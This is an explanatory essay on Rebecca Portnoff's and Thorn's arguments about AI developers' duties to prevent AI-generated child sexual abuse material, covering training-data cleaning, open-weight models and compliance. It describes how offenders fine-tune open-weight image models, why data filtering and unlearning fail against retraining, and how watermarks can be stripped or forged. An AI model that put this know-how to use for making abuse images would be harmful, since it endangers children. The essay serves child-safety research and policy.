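# Rebecca Portnoff on AI developers' responsibilities, open-weight models and training data

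## What does Rebecca Portnoff say AI developers are responsible for?

Rebecca Portnoff is a computer scientist and the vice president of data science at Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. She has worked on machine learning and child safety for about a decade, and much of her recent work concerns generative AI, software that produces images, video and text on request. She argues that the companies building this software can do a great deal to stop people from using it to make sexual images of children, and that they should act when they choose training data, when they release a model, and for as long as the model is in use.

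She made some of this case in interviews and some in writing with academic co-authors. The rest is guidance that Thorn published as an organisation.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or videos that show a child being sexually abused or depict a child in a sexually explicit way. AI-generated CSAM (AIG-CSAM) is made wholly or partly with generative AI, and ranges from fully synthetic pictures to ordinary photographs of real children that have been altered. Platforms look for known CSAM with hashes, digital fingerprints that let a computer recognise a copy of a file without anyone viewing it. Hashes cannot catch images that nobody has catalogued, including every newly generated one. To find those, companies need classifiers, which are programs that estimate from a picture's content whether it shows abuse and are sometimes wrong.

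An image generator is mostly a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer has adjusted by training on captioned pictures. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers, where they can check users' requests and block outputs. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Portnoff and many other writers call these open-weight models "open-source". People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new data to change what it can produce. Most fine-tuning is innocuous, but offenders also fine-tune models on abuse images.

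### The harms, and the claim that there are none

In Pondering AI's *Generating Safety Not Abuse with Dr. Rebecca Portnoff*, Portnoff told interviewer Kimberly Nevala about three kinds of harm. First, victims take longer to identify. Investigators already search enormous volumes of material for children who are in danger now, and photorealistic synthetic images add to that material. Second, known victims are abused again. Survivors experience each reappearance of their images as a fresh trauma, and offenders now fine-tune open-weight models on those images to make new ones of the same child. Third, harm has become easier to commit. "Nudifying" apps turn innocent photographs into sexual ones, which extortionists use for blackmail and some minors use to bully classmates.

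*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) sets out to rebut the idea that wholly synthetic images may harm no one. The philosophers Moen and Sterri explored a version of this idea in 2018, before current image generators existed. They suggested that the material may not be harmful in itself if no real child takes part, and that it might even prevent offences by giving some people another outlet. Portnoff co-wrote the 2025 paper in a personal capacity, not for Thorn.

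They first reply that real children are often involved. Developers trained some widely used models on LAION-5B, a dataset that contained links to CSAM. Offenders also fine-tune models on pictures of particular children, or edit photographs of them. In response to the idea that generated images could serve as an outlet, they point out that harm reduction with drugs depends on measured doses and supervision. Nobody supervises a person generating images on a home computer, and nothing limits how many images they make or how extreme the images become.

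Ó Ciardha and colleagues also argue that use may escalate, but the evidence for this is thinner. They cite a 2022 study by Insoll and colleagues in which CSAM users who viewed more of it, and more extreme kinds, were more likely to seek contact with children. That is an association among people who had already sought out such material, so it doesn't show whether viewing drives contact or whether the most dangerous people do more of both. Some population-level studies have instead found lower rates of offending where pornography, including CSAM, became easier to get. Ó Ciardha and colleagues correctly reply that these were natural experiments without controls, but that leaves the causal question open. They themselves call the evidence linking harm-minimising beliefs to offending "scant".

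AIG-CSAM can cause harm even if the escalation claim is wrong, however. An investigator who finds a photorealistic picture of a child who does not exist still has to establish that the child is not real. Whatever effect the picture had on the person who made it, this work takes time and may delay help for a real child. The paper concedes that carefully controlled synthetic material, distinct from AIG-CSAM and never built from depictions of real children, might help some individuals not to offend. It argues that the burden of proof should fall on whoever claims the material is harmless.

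### How much of it there is

In their 2024 guidance, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit network for responsible technology, called the prevalence of AIG-CSAM "small, but growing". Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a Thorn survey from that period in which one in ten minors knew of peers who had used generative AI to make explicit images of other children. In a 2024 study by Thorn and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), 11% of the financial extortion reports whose tactics the researchers could identify involved fabricated sexual imagery.

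NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child exploitation from companies and the public. NCMEC recorded 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

Most of that last jump came from Amazon's AI division, which filed 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports. NCMEC says these reports concerned potential CSAM that Amazon had detected in AI training datasets, so they have little to do with people generating images. Amazon had gathered the data from elsewhere and removed the abuse material before training, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). This is roughly what Portnoff asks developers to do, but it inflated the figure people were quoting as a measure of AI abuse.

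None of Amazon's 1.1 million reports contained information that investigators could act on. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon attributed this to the data coming from external sources and said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would lack the necessary detail. Thorn advises developers to know where their data comes from.

The misreading spread widely. In a letter, Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society blamed NCMEC's reporting form, which had a single checkbox for known CSAM in training data, newly generated images and text prompts. Techdirt reported that nearly 80% of the "Generative AI" reports from the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated CSAM. *Position* (2026), by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, repeats the error. It opens by comparing more than 440,000 reports "of AI-generated material" in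 the first half of 2025 with 7,000 for 2023 and 2024 together. NCMEC's figures for those two years add up to about 72,000. The comparison therefore overstates the rise, both by counting training-data finds as generated images and by starting from far too low a base.

Excluding Amazon's reports leaves about 400,000, which is still roughly six times the 2024 total and about 2% of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds that NCMEC's *The work never stops* gives for 2025. The remaining reports are also of several kinds, including more than 12,000 of CSAM that other companies found in training data, more than 30,000 of users who tried to generate abuse images from a file they uploaded, and just over 7,000 of users who generated or possessed AIG-CSAM.

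The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, provides a cleaner measure because it counts images it has identified itself. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. A hotline's count depends partly on where it looks, so these figures don't estimate the total in circulation, but they do show growth that training-data scans cannot explain.

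### Duties at each stage of a model's life

*Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which Thorn wrote with All Tech Is Human and several companies, is the fullest statement of what developers are responsible for. It begins with the history of the internet. Engineers worried early about attackers breaking into networks, but a comparable discussion about people using networks to harm children began only in the 1990s. By then, the trade in child sexual abuse material, once limited to small groups using the post, was growing into a problem that every large platform now has to police. Thorn wants AI companies to look for the danger while they are still designing their products. Portnoff makes the same complaint, telling Pondering AI that child safety work is still "mostly in reactive mode".

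The guidance sets out nine principles, three for each stage.

| Stage | Principles | One concrete duty |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | Source training data responsibly and keep abuse material out of it; stress-test models throughout development; mark AI output so that others can recognise it, even when someone tries to remove the mark | Scan any new dataset that may not have been audited, using hashes and classifiers; exclude abuse material before training, and report it where applicable |
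| Deploy | Guard products against abusive content and conduct; host models responsibly; encourage developers to take ownership of safety | Assess a model's potential to produce AIG-CSAM before hosting it, and put mitigations in place first |
| Maintain | Stop services from widening access to harmful tools; invest in research; fight CSAM and AIG-CSAM on platforms | Remove from platforms and search results any model built to produce AIG-CSAM and any service that "nudifies" children |

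Thorn specifies which of these duties apply to developers, to platforms that host models or datasets, to social networks and to search engines. It asks only open-weight developers to try not to include both pictures of children and adult sexual content in the same training data. This is because a model can combine ideas it learned separately into one it never saw, an ability called compositional generalization. A company that keeps its weights private can also filter requests and results. Training choices matter more once a company has published its weights, because users can switch off a filter far more easily than they can retrain a model.

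The guidance has some acknowledged gaps. It leans towards the law and resources of richer countries, and it leaves out app stores, domain registrars and the firms that rent out computing power.

### Responsibility without blame

Portnoff told Pondering AI that responsibility "is not about blame", which she keeps mainly for offenders. In her view, everyone else, including a company whose product strangers misuse, shares responsibility for stopping the abuse. The size of each share depends on "how much power you have", not on how much harm you have done.

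In Portnoff's view, a developer has responsibilities even if it meant no harm, somebody else did the fine-tuning, or nobody can prove that its model caused a particular image. A search engine that trained no model also has a responsibility if it can make a nudifying app hard to find.

If duty follows power, then most of an open-weight developer's duty falls before release, though Portnoff does not spell this out. The developer has enormous power over the model until then but very little afterwards, since nobody can recall the copies.

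Google has more power than a small start-up, so it has greater duties, but the principle doesn't determine how much either company must do. Portnoff acknowledges that small companies focused on survival may find it hard to invest in safety research. The detailed measures in Thorn's guidance have to define how much is enough, and they matter only if companies follow them.

### Whether the companies comply

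Thorn (2024) lists ten companies that committed to the principles that April: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined in July. Hugging Face, which runs one of the largest model-hosting platforms, appears on the cover of the 2024 guidance but not among the signatories.

Portnoff told Pondering AI that she has three ways to put these promises into practice. Signatories publish progress reports so the public can see the gaps. Standards bodies write the principles into technical standards, and auditors can check whether companies meet them, as they already do in computer security. Legislators deal with the companies that "don't bother with best practices".

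Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended quarterly progress reports, but only Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke agreed to them, according to Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*. The others chose to report annually. The first report to cover all eleven companies runs from April 2024 to April 2025. In that report, *Safety by Design*, Portnoff and Simpson (2025) acknowledge that the companies supplied the information themselves and that Thorn did not audit it. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI did not answer the survey and only linked to documents they had already published. No second annual report appears to have come out by early December 2026.

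The most useful parts of the report are the lists headed "Not Yet Implemented", which compare what a company did with what it promised. They cover only the four companies that let Thorn publish this comparison, so they don't show that these four performed worst. Civitai, which hosts models that its users upload, was not assessing new models for their capacity to produce abuse material before making them available. Invoke's paid service did not check for abuse images in users' uploads or its models' output. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, had not begun consistent stress-testing. Mistral AI did not check for abusive output on its cloud service. All four marked AI images, directly or through a supplier, but had not tested whether the marks could withstand deliberate removal.

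The report also contains large numbers that are hard to interpret. Civitai says it caught 338,292 prompts seeking exploitative content and took down 282 models. Mistral AI says it has audited 100% of its datasets, but Portnoff and Simpson add in a footnote that the figure refers to a general filter for adult content, which can miss features specific to CSAM. Thorn's own summary, *Safety by Design* (2025), concludes that Safety by Design "is effective" when companies implement it rigorously. The figures show activity but do not establish that conclusion, and nobody can tell from the prompts Civitai caught how many it missed. Thorn also has an interest in the result, since it supplies detection tools to some signatories, including OpenAI.

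In 2026, Kale and colleagues ran a check that did not depend on the companies' answers. They looked for model cards (short documents that describe a model and how its makers tested it) in the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators. Nine had a card, but only two of those cards, both for OpenAI's Sora video models, discussed child safety and CSAM. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika, Luma and Runway's Gen 4.5 had no public card.

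The signatories had promised to "endeavor" to publish a child safety section for their models. They made six of the 14 generators, and the cards for four of those six have no such section. Two of the four, DALL-E 3 and Stability AI's SDXL, date from 2023, before the promise. The other two, Google's Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1, came after it.

Kale and colleagues warn that missing documentation does not prove missing safeguards. Google, for example, told Portnoff and Simpson that it had written more than 19,000 adversarial prompts for child safety tests and evaluated over 700,000 model responses in 2024. If that is right, Google ran child safety tests but failed to disclose them. An outsider still cannot tell from the cards whether anyone ran such tests on Imagen 4 or Veo 3.1.

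All five generators without a card come from companies that never signed, so the progress reports put no pressure on them. Portnoff's other two routes, standards and regulation, could reach those companies. A working group that Thorn helped to set up at the IEEE, the engineering body behind the Wi-Fi standard, voted in September 2025 to send a draft child safety standard to ballot. Thorn also says it helped secure a provision in the European Union's code of practice for AI under which companies document how they remove CSAM from training data. Portnoff wants more regulation like that provision. Most regulation she sees deals with synthetic images after someone has made them, and she told Pondering AI that this misses "how that tech is built in the first place".

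## Does removing abuse images from training data make a model safe?

Removing abuse images from training data does not by itself make a model safe, because a model trained without them can sometimes generate them anyway. Portnoff still thinks every developer has to remove them, partly for the sake of the children in the images. It is harder to decide what else a developer has to remove.

### The abuse images in LAION-5B

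Much of what the public knows about CSAM in training data comes from one dataset, LAION-5B. LAION, a nonprofit that builds open datasets for machine learning research, released it in 2022. It has more than 5.85 billion entries, each with a caption and a link to a picture on the public web. The dataset contains no pictures itself, so developers who want to train on it run a program that downloads whatever is still at the links. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular family of open-weight image models, trained on parts of LAION-5B.

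*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (David Thiel, 2023) describes how a Stanford team searched LAION-5B for CSAM. The team could not lawfully browse for such pictures, so it used software. It checked files against known CSAM using both exact hashes, which match only identical files, and Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which can match a picture even after small edits. It also looked for entries that closely resembled those it had already found, and ran classifiers. Outside parties then verified many of the new candidates.

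The search found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. Thiel considered this an undercount. Many links had gone dead since earlier developers downloaded the pictures, so nobody could check what they had led to. The hash lists and classifiers would also have missed some material.

Even so, 3,226 entries are only about one in every 1.8 million in the dataset. A developer who used only part of the dataset may have downloaded only some of them. We can't tell from the count how much any model learned from these entries, but the harm to the children pictured doesn't depend on that.

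In its response, LAION (2023) pointed out that it distributes links, not images, and that it had filtered the dataset for illegal content before releasing it. However, the filters had missed the links. LAION withdrew its datasets "in an abundance of caution".

LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, after comparing the dataset with lists from child protection organisations and removing 2,236 links. That is about a thousand fewer than the number of suspected instances from 2023, although the two counts may not cover the same links. Abuse images that were on none of the lists may remain.

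The clean-up also did not change models that developers had already trained. Thiel had made recommendations about altering and hosting those models as well as about the dataset. Kale and colleagues explain why fixing a trained model is difficult. The reliable remedy is to retrain it from scratch without the harmful data, which can be prohibitively expensive, and whoever discovers the problem may have to persuade a different company to do it. Cheaper techniques try to erase a concept from a finished model, but they offer only probabilistic assurance that it is gone.

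### Two routes to the same ability

Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, a 2024 case study of Stable Diffusion 1.5, identifies two problems with that model's training data. The data included CSAM, and it included sexually explicit pictures of adults alongside ordinary pictures of children.

A model can learn to produce AIG-CSAM directly from abuse images, or by combining what it learned from the two lawful kinds of picture. The ability to combine concepts this way, called compositional generalization, also lets a model draw an astronaut on a horse after seeing astronauts and horses separately. Developers want their models to have this general ability, which is one reason the problem is hard to fix.

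Portnoff's position on training data therefore has two parts. The first is that developers have an ethical duty to detect, remove and report CSAM, even if removing it makes no measurable difference to the model. Thorn bases its version of the argument on consent. A child cannot consent to sexual activity with an adult, and recording it is also abuse, so a developer can never get permission to use the material, as it might with a copyrighted photograph.

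Removing CSAM is necessary but not sufficient, because the training data can still combine lawful pictures of children with adult sexual content. Developers should therefore avoid training the same model on both. This is harder than removing CSAM, since they have to discard data that is legal and, in the case of children's pictures, useful.

The recommendation would be strong if developers could separate the two categories completely. They can't do that in a dataset of billions of pictures, so we need to know what happens when they miss some. Researchers can't test this directly because deliberately generating AIG-CSAM is illegal in the United States, even for a safety test, so they have to use harmless stand-ins.

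### Blonde hair and eyeglasses

Kale and colleagues trained small image models on photographs of celebrities' faces. In one experiment, the training data included 4,000 pictures of blonde people without eyeglasses and a varying number of pictures of non-blonde people with eyeglasses. No picture showed both features. They then measured how often a model produced a blonde person wearing eyeglasses.

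The models combined the two features about 0.1% of the time with 750 eyeglasses pictures in the training data, and 1.5% of the time with 1,000. The combination seems to become much more likely once the training data contains enough examples, so if a developer could remove enough pictures to get below that threshold, the rest might do little harm.

But 0.1% is a rate per attempt, and a person can make many attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1-(1-r)^n. That chance reaches 95% after about 3,000 attempts at a rate of 0.1%, and after about 200 at a rate of 1.5%. An ordinary graphics processor makes an image in seconds, so 3,000 attempts would take hours.

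The same team also tested what a model could do, rather than what it tended to do by default. This test used black hair instead of blonde, and the success rates were far higher.

| Eyeglasses pictures in training data | What the test measured | Success per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | Default tendency | About 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 1,000 | Default tendency | 1.5% | About 200 |
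| 64 | Capability | 9% | About 32 |
| 250 | Capability | 27% | About 10 |

The capability figures matter more for child safety because the people to worry about are deliberately trying to produce abuse images. By those figures, even 64 leftover pictures are too many. Kale and colleagues conclude that partial cleaning may be effective "though the bar is high", which seems a little generous.

The experimental setup was very different from a commercial image generator. The models were small, the pictures were all faces, and hair colour and eyeglasses may be easier or harder to combine than the concepts they stand in for. The researchers do not know how the threshold changes as models grow. But they have shown that a model can combine two features with no example of the combination in its training data, and that the risk can be serious even when the failure rate is low.

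### Trying to remove every child

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, ran a test closer to what Thorn recommends. They tried to remove all pictures of children from the training data, then measured whether the resulting models could still depict a child wearing glasses. Glasses stood in for sexual content because both can change how recognisable a person is and whether they look like a child.

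Creţu and colleagues had considered removing other things. An earlier team had trained a model on data without people and could not get it to depict them, but few customers would want such a model. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 tried the more obvious choice, filtering out adult sexual content, but other researchers later showed that the developers' models could still generate sexually explicit images. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove images of children because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct".

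Pictures of children are still hard to detect automatically. Researchers compared more than 20 automated methods that used the picture, the caption or both, and the best one found 93.9% of the pictures of children. In a dataset with billions of entries, the remaining 6% would amount to millions of pictures. Even a detector that found 99.9% would miss about 140,000 in a dataset of two billion, if 7% of the pictures showed children, as in one of the datasets the researchers used. That is only 0.007% of the data, but nobody yet knows whether the share or the number of pictures matters more.

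Creţu and colleagues then trained models from scratch on two public datasets, with and without filtering, and asked people to judge the results. Filtering made the models noticeably less likely to produce a child wearing glasses, but the result was still not rare. At most 12 prompts were enough for a 95% chance of at least one success, which by the same formula means that more than one attempt in five succeeded. For the larger dataset, nine prompts were enough. The children in the images also looked older, about 15 on average compared with seven or eight without filtering, but this is only a partial benefit because 15-year-olds are still children.

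To catch as many children as it did, the best filtering method wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children in its test set. It removed 27% of one training dataset, although only about 7% of that dataset showed children, so roughly three-quarters of the pictures it removed had no children in them. One model trained on filtered data became worse at drawing playgrounds, presumably because most of the playgrounds in the original data had children in them. However, overall measures of image quality barely changed. On this evidence, a developer would lose only a modest amount by filtering.

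To test what a perfect filter would achieve, Creţu and colleagues asked an existing model for a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. About a hundred attempts with different descriptions failed to produce it. This suggests that complete removal can work against people who use a model without modifying it, at least for a concept as distinctive as a cartoon character. It did not work against people who could fine-tune the model, because they taught it the character.

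Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering training data give limited protection to closed-weight models and none to open-weight ones. Thorn addressed its advice on separation to open-weight developers because their users can switch off filters. But those users can also fine-tune the models, so the advice offers the least protection in the setting Thorn wrote it for.

Portnoff and her co-authors do not dispute the finding. Kale and colleagues cite it as evidence that partial filtering is not enough, and they call for research on models that cannot combine the two concepts. One idea is to keep sensitive data in a separate store that the model consults and the developer can cut off. The developer would still have to recognise which data is sensitive, and the model may become worse at harmless tasks.

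Separation can still be worth doing, although it can't guarantee that a model is safe. It hinders anyone who does not fine-tune the model, and a company that keeps its weights private can use it alongside its filters.

### What stands in the developers' way

A developer who accepts all this still has to search the data, and the first obstacle is its size. The most accurate method that Creţu and colleagues tested took 0.17 seconds per picture on one dataset. At that rate, a single machine would need more than ten years to search two billion pictures. Companies can divide the work among many machines, but the total would still be close to 100,000 hours of processor time. Creţu and colleagues put the training of the early Stable Diffusion models at tens of thousands of hours, so finding the children in the pictures could take about as much processor time as training the model.

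Removing all images of children is much more burdensome than removing known CSAM, since comparing a file with a list of hashes is quick. The obstacle to removing known CSAM is access to those lists. According to Kale and colleagues, AI developers can get them through organisations such as NCMEC, but the general public cannot. That could exclude volunteers and academics who assemble open datasets, unless they find a partner, as LAION did with the IWF.

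Good classifiers for unknown CSAM are also hard to build, because a company needs examples and in most cases the law rightly forbids it to have them. Human reviewers could check uncertain cases, but the work can traumatise them.

Portnoff's answers to these problems are mostly in work she co-wrote. Developers can block websites known to host CSAM before downloading anything, which reduces the amount they have to search. Hotlines already hold abuse material legally and can give organisations that build detection tools limited, secure access to it. Kale and colleagues want AI companies to form such partnerships and to ask survivors what they think about partial cleaning. The last suggestion is a good one, because survivors whose pictures remain in the data may not consider 99.9% removal a success, even if the developer does.

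These answers are most convincing for large companies. Amazon found abuse material in its own training data, which shows that a big developer can search at scale if it decides to. The answers are less convincing for a small laboratory with little money, for which the recommendations amount to using somebody else's tools.

Those tools may well be Thorn's. Thorn sells software that detects CSAM, so it stands to gain when developers accept a duty to scan their data. In 2023, the news site Balkan Insight reported that Thorn was lobbying for a European law on scanning for CSAM while selling software for that purpose. In its case study, Thorn is open about making detection tools and says that it does not create, host or distribute generative models. That disclosure helps, but Thorn still has a financial interest in developers scanning their data.

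Still, the argument doesn't depend on trusting Thorn. The evidence of CSAM in LAION-5B came from Stanford, and Creţu and colleagues work at universities and research institutes. Portnoff also co-wrote a paper concluding that detection is not enough, even though Thorn sells detectors. Thorn's commercial interest matters more when it judges how well existing measures work or recommends classifiers over a cheaper alternative.

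### The Jane Doe complaint

Several lawsuits now concern training data. In August 2026 a survivor of child sexual abuse, suing as Jane Doe, filed a proposed class action in California against xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The company had by then renamed itself SpaceXAI after merging with Elon Musk's SpaceX, according to Michigan Public (2026).

Doe alleges that xAI trained Grok on CSAM and then trained it further on images it had generated, according to the Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images*. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* reports that the complaint relies partly on Grok's terms of service. The complaint says these treat anything posted on the social network X as training material, and that Grok had therefore probably taken in any CSAM posted there over the past year. Doe is seeking damages under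 Masha's Law, which lets victims of such material sue, and wants the illegal material destroyed, according to AFP's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026).

The images of Doe's abuse have circulated for about 20 years, and child protection groups know them well. If xAI did train on them, it failed at the easiest part of what Portnoff asks for, because hash matching should catch images this well known.

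But the allegation will be hard to prove from Grok's output alone. Doe's lawyers say that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection used the fingerprints of known images to identify AI-generated ones of Doe on X, according to the Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*. But a match may only mean that a user gave Grok an existing picture, which it could alter without having trained on it. Evidence about the training data would have to come from xAI.

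Neither xAI nor SpaceX answered the newspaper's request for comment. In January, months before the suit, Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok, and implied that users were mainly responsible for what they made with it. The company took a similar position in late August, when it sued two users who face criminal charges over such images. It wants them to pay the costs of their victims' lawsuits against xAI.

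In a separate suit against Stability AI, amended in July 2026, the law firm Lieff Cabraser alleges that the company trained early models on a dataset known to contain CSAM. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports on an earlier class action, in which the plaintiff alleges that xAI did not filter sexual and abusive content out of its training data as its competitors do, and that Grok could not have made the deepfakes if xAI had done so. xAI may not have filtered its data, but the experiments don't support the claim that filtering would have made the deepfakes impossible. Creţu and colleagues filtered their data with the best method they had the resources to run, and their models still produced what they had tried to prevent.

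## What can be done about open-weight models that users retrain?

No known safeguard for open-weight image models reliably survives retraining. Portnoff accepts this, but she still expects developers who publish such models to build safeguards into them. In the best-documented case, offenders were using Stable Diffusion 1.5 within eight months of its release, and nobody can withdraw it.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

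According to Thorn's case study, several organisations contributed to the model. Runway ML, an AI company, released it in October 2022. Runway built on earlier work with a research group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, and Stability AI provided the computing power. The training images came from LAION-5B, which Stability AI and Hugging Face had helped to fund.

In June 2023, David Thiel, Melissa Stroebel and Portnoff published *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint report by Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory. They found that offenders were widely using Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make AIG-CSAM. In a sample of online communities dedicated to child sexual abuse, photorealistic AIG-CSAM still made up less than 1% of the abuse files shared. About 66% of the AI-generated images looked photorealistic.

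Thorn had updated the analysis by the time of its 2024 case study. The share was still around 1%, but 82.8% of the AI-generated images now looked photorealistic. Derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular models in those communities, so the added realism probably came more from people refining the old model than from a large developer releasing a new one.

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can change it for every user at once. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI updated their image tools in ways that let users strip people in photographs down to bikinis. By July 2026, Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused such a request when NPR tested them, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Runway can't do the same for Stable Diffusion 1.5, because everyone who downloaded it has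 a complete copy. Those copies and the derivative models people made from them still work, even though the model disappeared from Hugging Face in 2024. Publishing a corrected version wouldn't help much, since offenders have no reason to switch to it.

In 2026, Kale and colleagues wrote that most AI-generated abuse material still derives from open-weight models. This may be right, but it is hard to check. In one case now before a court, a man allegedly used Grok, whose weights are private, to make about 7,000 explicit images and videos from one photograph of his stepdaughter. The alleged total is higher than the number of AI-generated abuse images the IWF identified in the first half of 2026. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that hotlines find only a small part of what people make with either kind of model.

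### Why the original developer is still responsible

Portnoff told Pondering AI that a good-faith open-weight developer could follow every Safety by Design measure "to a T" and a technically skilled offender could still easily undo the safeguards by fine-tuning the model. Thorn similarly believes that even if the builders of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had cleaned their data and followed every other good practice, the effect would probably have been limited unless the hobbyists who retrained the model had done the same.

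One reason to hold developers responsible for measures that other people can undo is that some of the harm doesn't depend on what happens later. Thorn points out that a model trained on CSAM has different weights from one trained on the same data without it, so the abuse images have shaped everything the model produces, however slightly, including innocent pictures. Scholars disagree about whether a model that has memorised pictures counts as a copy of them, but Thorn's argument doesn't depend on the answer.

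Safeguards also matter for people who never retrain the model, and they may matter for hobbyists who retrain it but mean no harm. According to Thorn, the derivative models most popular with offenders were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained further on adult sexual content. Many of the hobbyists who make such models may want only lawful pictures of adults. But the original model could already depict children, so their versions had learned both concepts. If the builders had left children out of the training data, fewer people would have made a dangerous model by accident. The filtering experiments didn't test this, and filtering wouldn't stop someone who set out to make abuse images.

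The remaining reason is Portnoff's principle that responsibility comes with power. Training the early Stable Diffusion models took hundreds of processors, which very few hobbyists could afford, so nearly everyone else starts from a model that a large developer has published. The principle also helps divide responsibility when several organisations share the work. LAION could have checked the dataset more thoroughly, Stability AI could have attached conditions to its computing power, and Runway decided to publish. Thorn does not divide responsibility this way, but it is a natural reading of what Portnoff says.

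### Why filtering worked better in a text model

Creţu and colleagues dismissed filtering as a protection for open-weight image models partly because they could easily undo it. After fine-tuning, their filtered models needed at most one more attempt than unfiltered ones to produce an image of a child wearing glasses. Filtering also made no significant difference when they adapted a model to depict one particular child. This matters because offenders who make new images of a known victim also want to depict one particular child.

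A study of text models seems to suggest the opposite. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from a training dataset, then trained language models on the rest. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, more than ten times as long as the best protections that developers add after training. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did, and the researchers saw no damage to unrelated abilities.

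The most important difference is probably how hard it is to get the data needed to undo the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues think good retraining data may be the bottleneck in biology. The research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous dataset would need scarcer expertise. But ordinary pictures of children are everywhere, and many offenders already have collections of abuse images.

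The two teams also removed different kinds of material. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. They tested models that another team had filtered for toxic content and found that the filtering did not consistently make the models more resistant to fine-tuning. A child's appearance is neither a precise fact nor a tendency, but I doubt filtering would work as well for it as for facts, because a model that can draw people has already learned most of what it needs to draw children.

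The studies also define success differently. O'Brien and colleagues scored their models on multiple-choice questions, where a model needs many correct answers to do well. Someone generating images can discard every failure and keep the one picture that worked. Imperfect filtering can't explain the whole gap, because Creţu and colleagues taught a model a cartoon character that had never been in its training data.

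The difference between the results is also smaller than it looks. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount", since anyone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. Their filtered models could also still use dangerous information that somebody supplied. Filtering seems most worthwhile when the missing material is scarce and hard to recreate, but that doesn't describe well what an offender needs to retrain an image model.

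### Remedies still in research

Portnoff told Pondering AI that a breakthrough in making models withstand harmful fine-tuning "ultimately will be necessary". One approach is to train a model so that it stops working properly if someone fine-tunes it for a forbidden purpose. Researchers first proposed this for classifiers and have since tried similar ideas on image generators.

Child safety makes the task harder. Ideally, a model would accept fine-tuning on pictures of children or on adult content, both of which are lawful, but resist fine-tuning on the two together. Kale and colleagues say this is largely unexplored. Many methods also need examples of the material they are meant to block, an obstacle that makers of classifiers face too. Kale and colleagues therefore want methods that work without such examples.

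Unlearning, which takes less computing than retraining from scratch, can suppress a concept in a finished model, but users can sometimes restore it. A likely reason, which O'Brien and colleagues draw from work on language models, is that training a finished model further tends to leave the underlying knowledge in place. For CSAM, Kale and colleagues want a strict guarantee that the abuse images no longer affect anything the model produces, and these unlearning methods can't provide one.

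Watermarks can help investigators recognise an image as AI-generated and trace the model behind it, though they don't stop anyone from making one. Some researchers have built the watermark into the model's weights, so that the model adds it automatically. Users can still remove many of these marks, and Kale and colleagues report that marks that better survive fine-tuning tend to be easier to forge. A forged mark could be worse than none, because investigators might dismiss a photograph of a real child as synthetic.

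All of this would protect only future models. Even a perfect method would leave Stable Diffusion 1.5 as it is.

### Reaching the hobbyists

Companies have some reason to follow Thorn's guidance, if only to avoid lawsuits and bad press, but a hobbyist who shares models under a pseudonym faces less risk of either. Thorn admits that it had not spoken to hobbyists directly, so its account of their views is anecdotal. Its impression was that they disagree about whether AIG-CSAM is harmful and doubt that safeguards work. The experiments give some support to their doubts about safeguards.

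Thorn recommends education and wants developers to publish figures from before and after they introduce a safeguard, which might persuade doubters. It also suggests that large institutions release datasets that they have screened for CSAM and that an outside body has audited. This is practical because hobbyists have no access to the hash lists.

Screened datasets would help less with hobbyists who deliberately train on adult content. Thorn advises keeping that content apart from pictures of children, but to do so hobbyists would need to start from a model that, unlike Stable Diffusion 1.5, had never learned to depict children.

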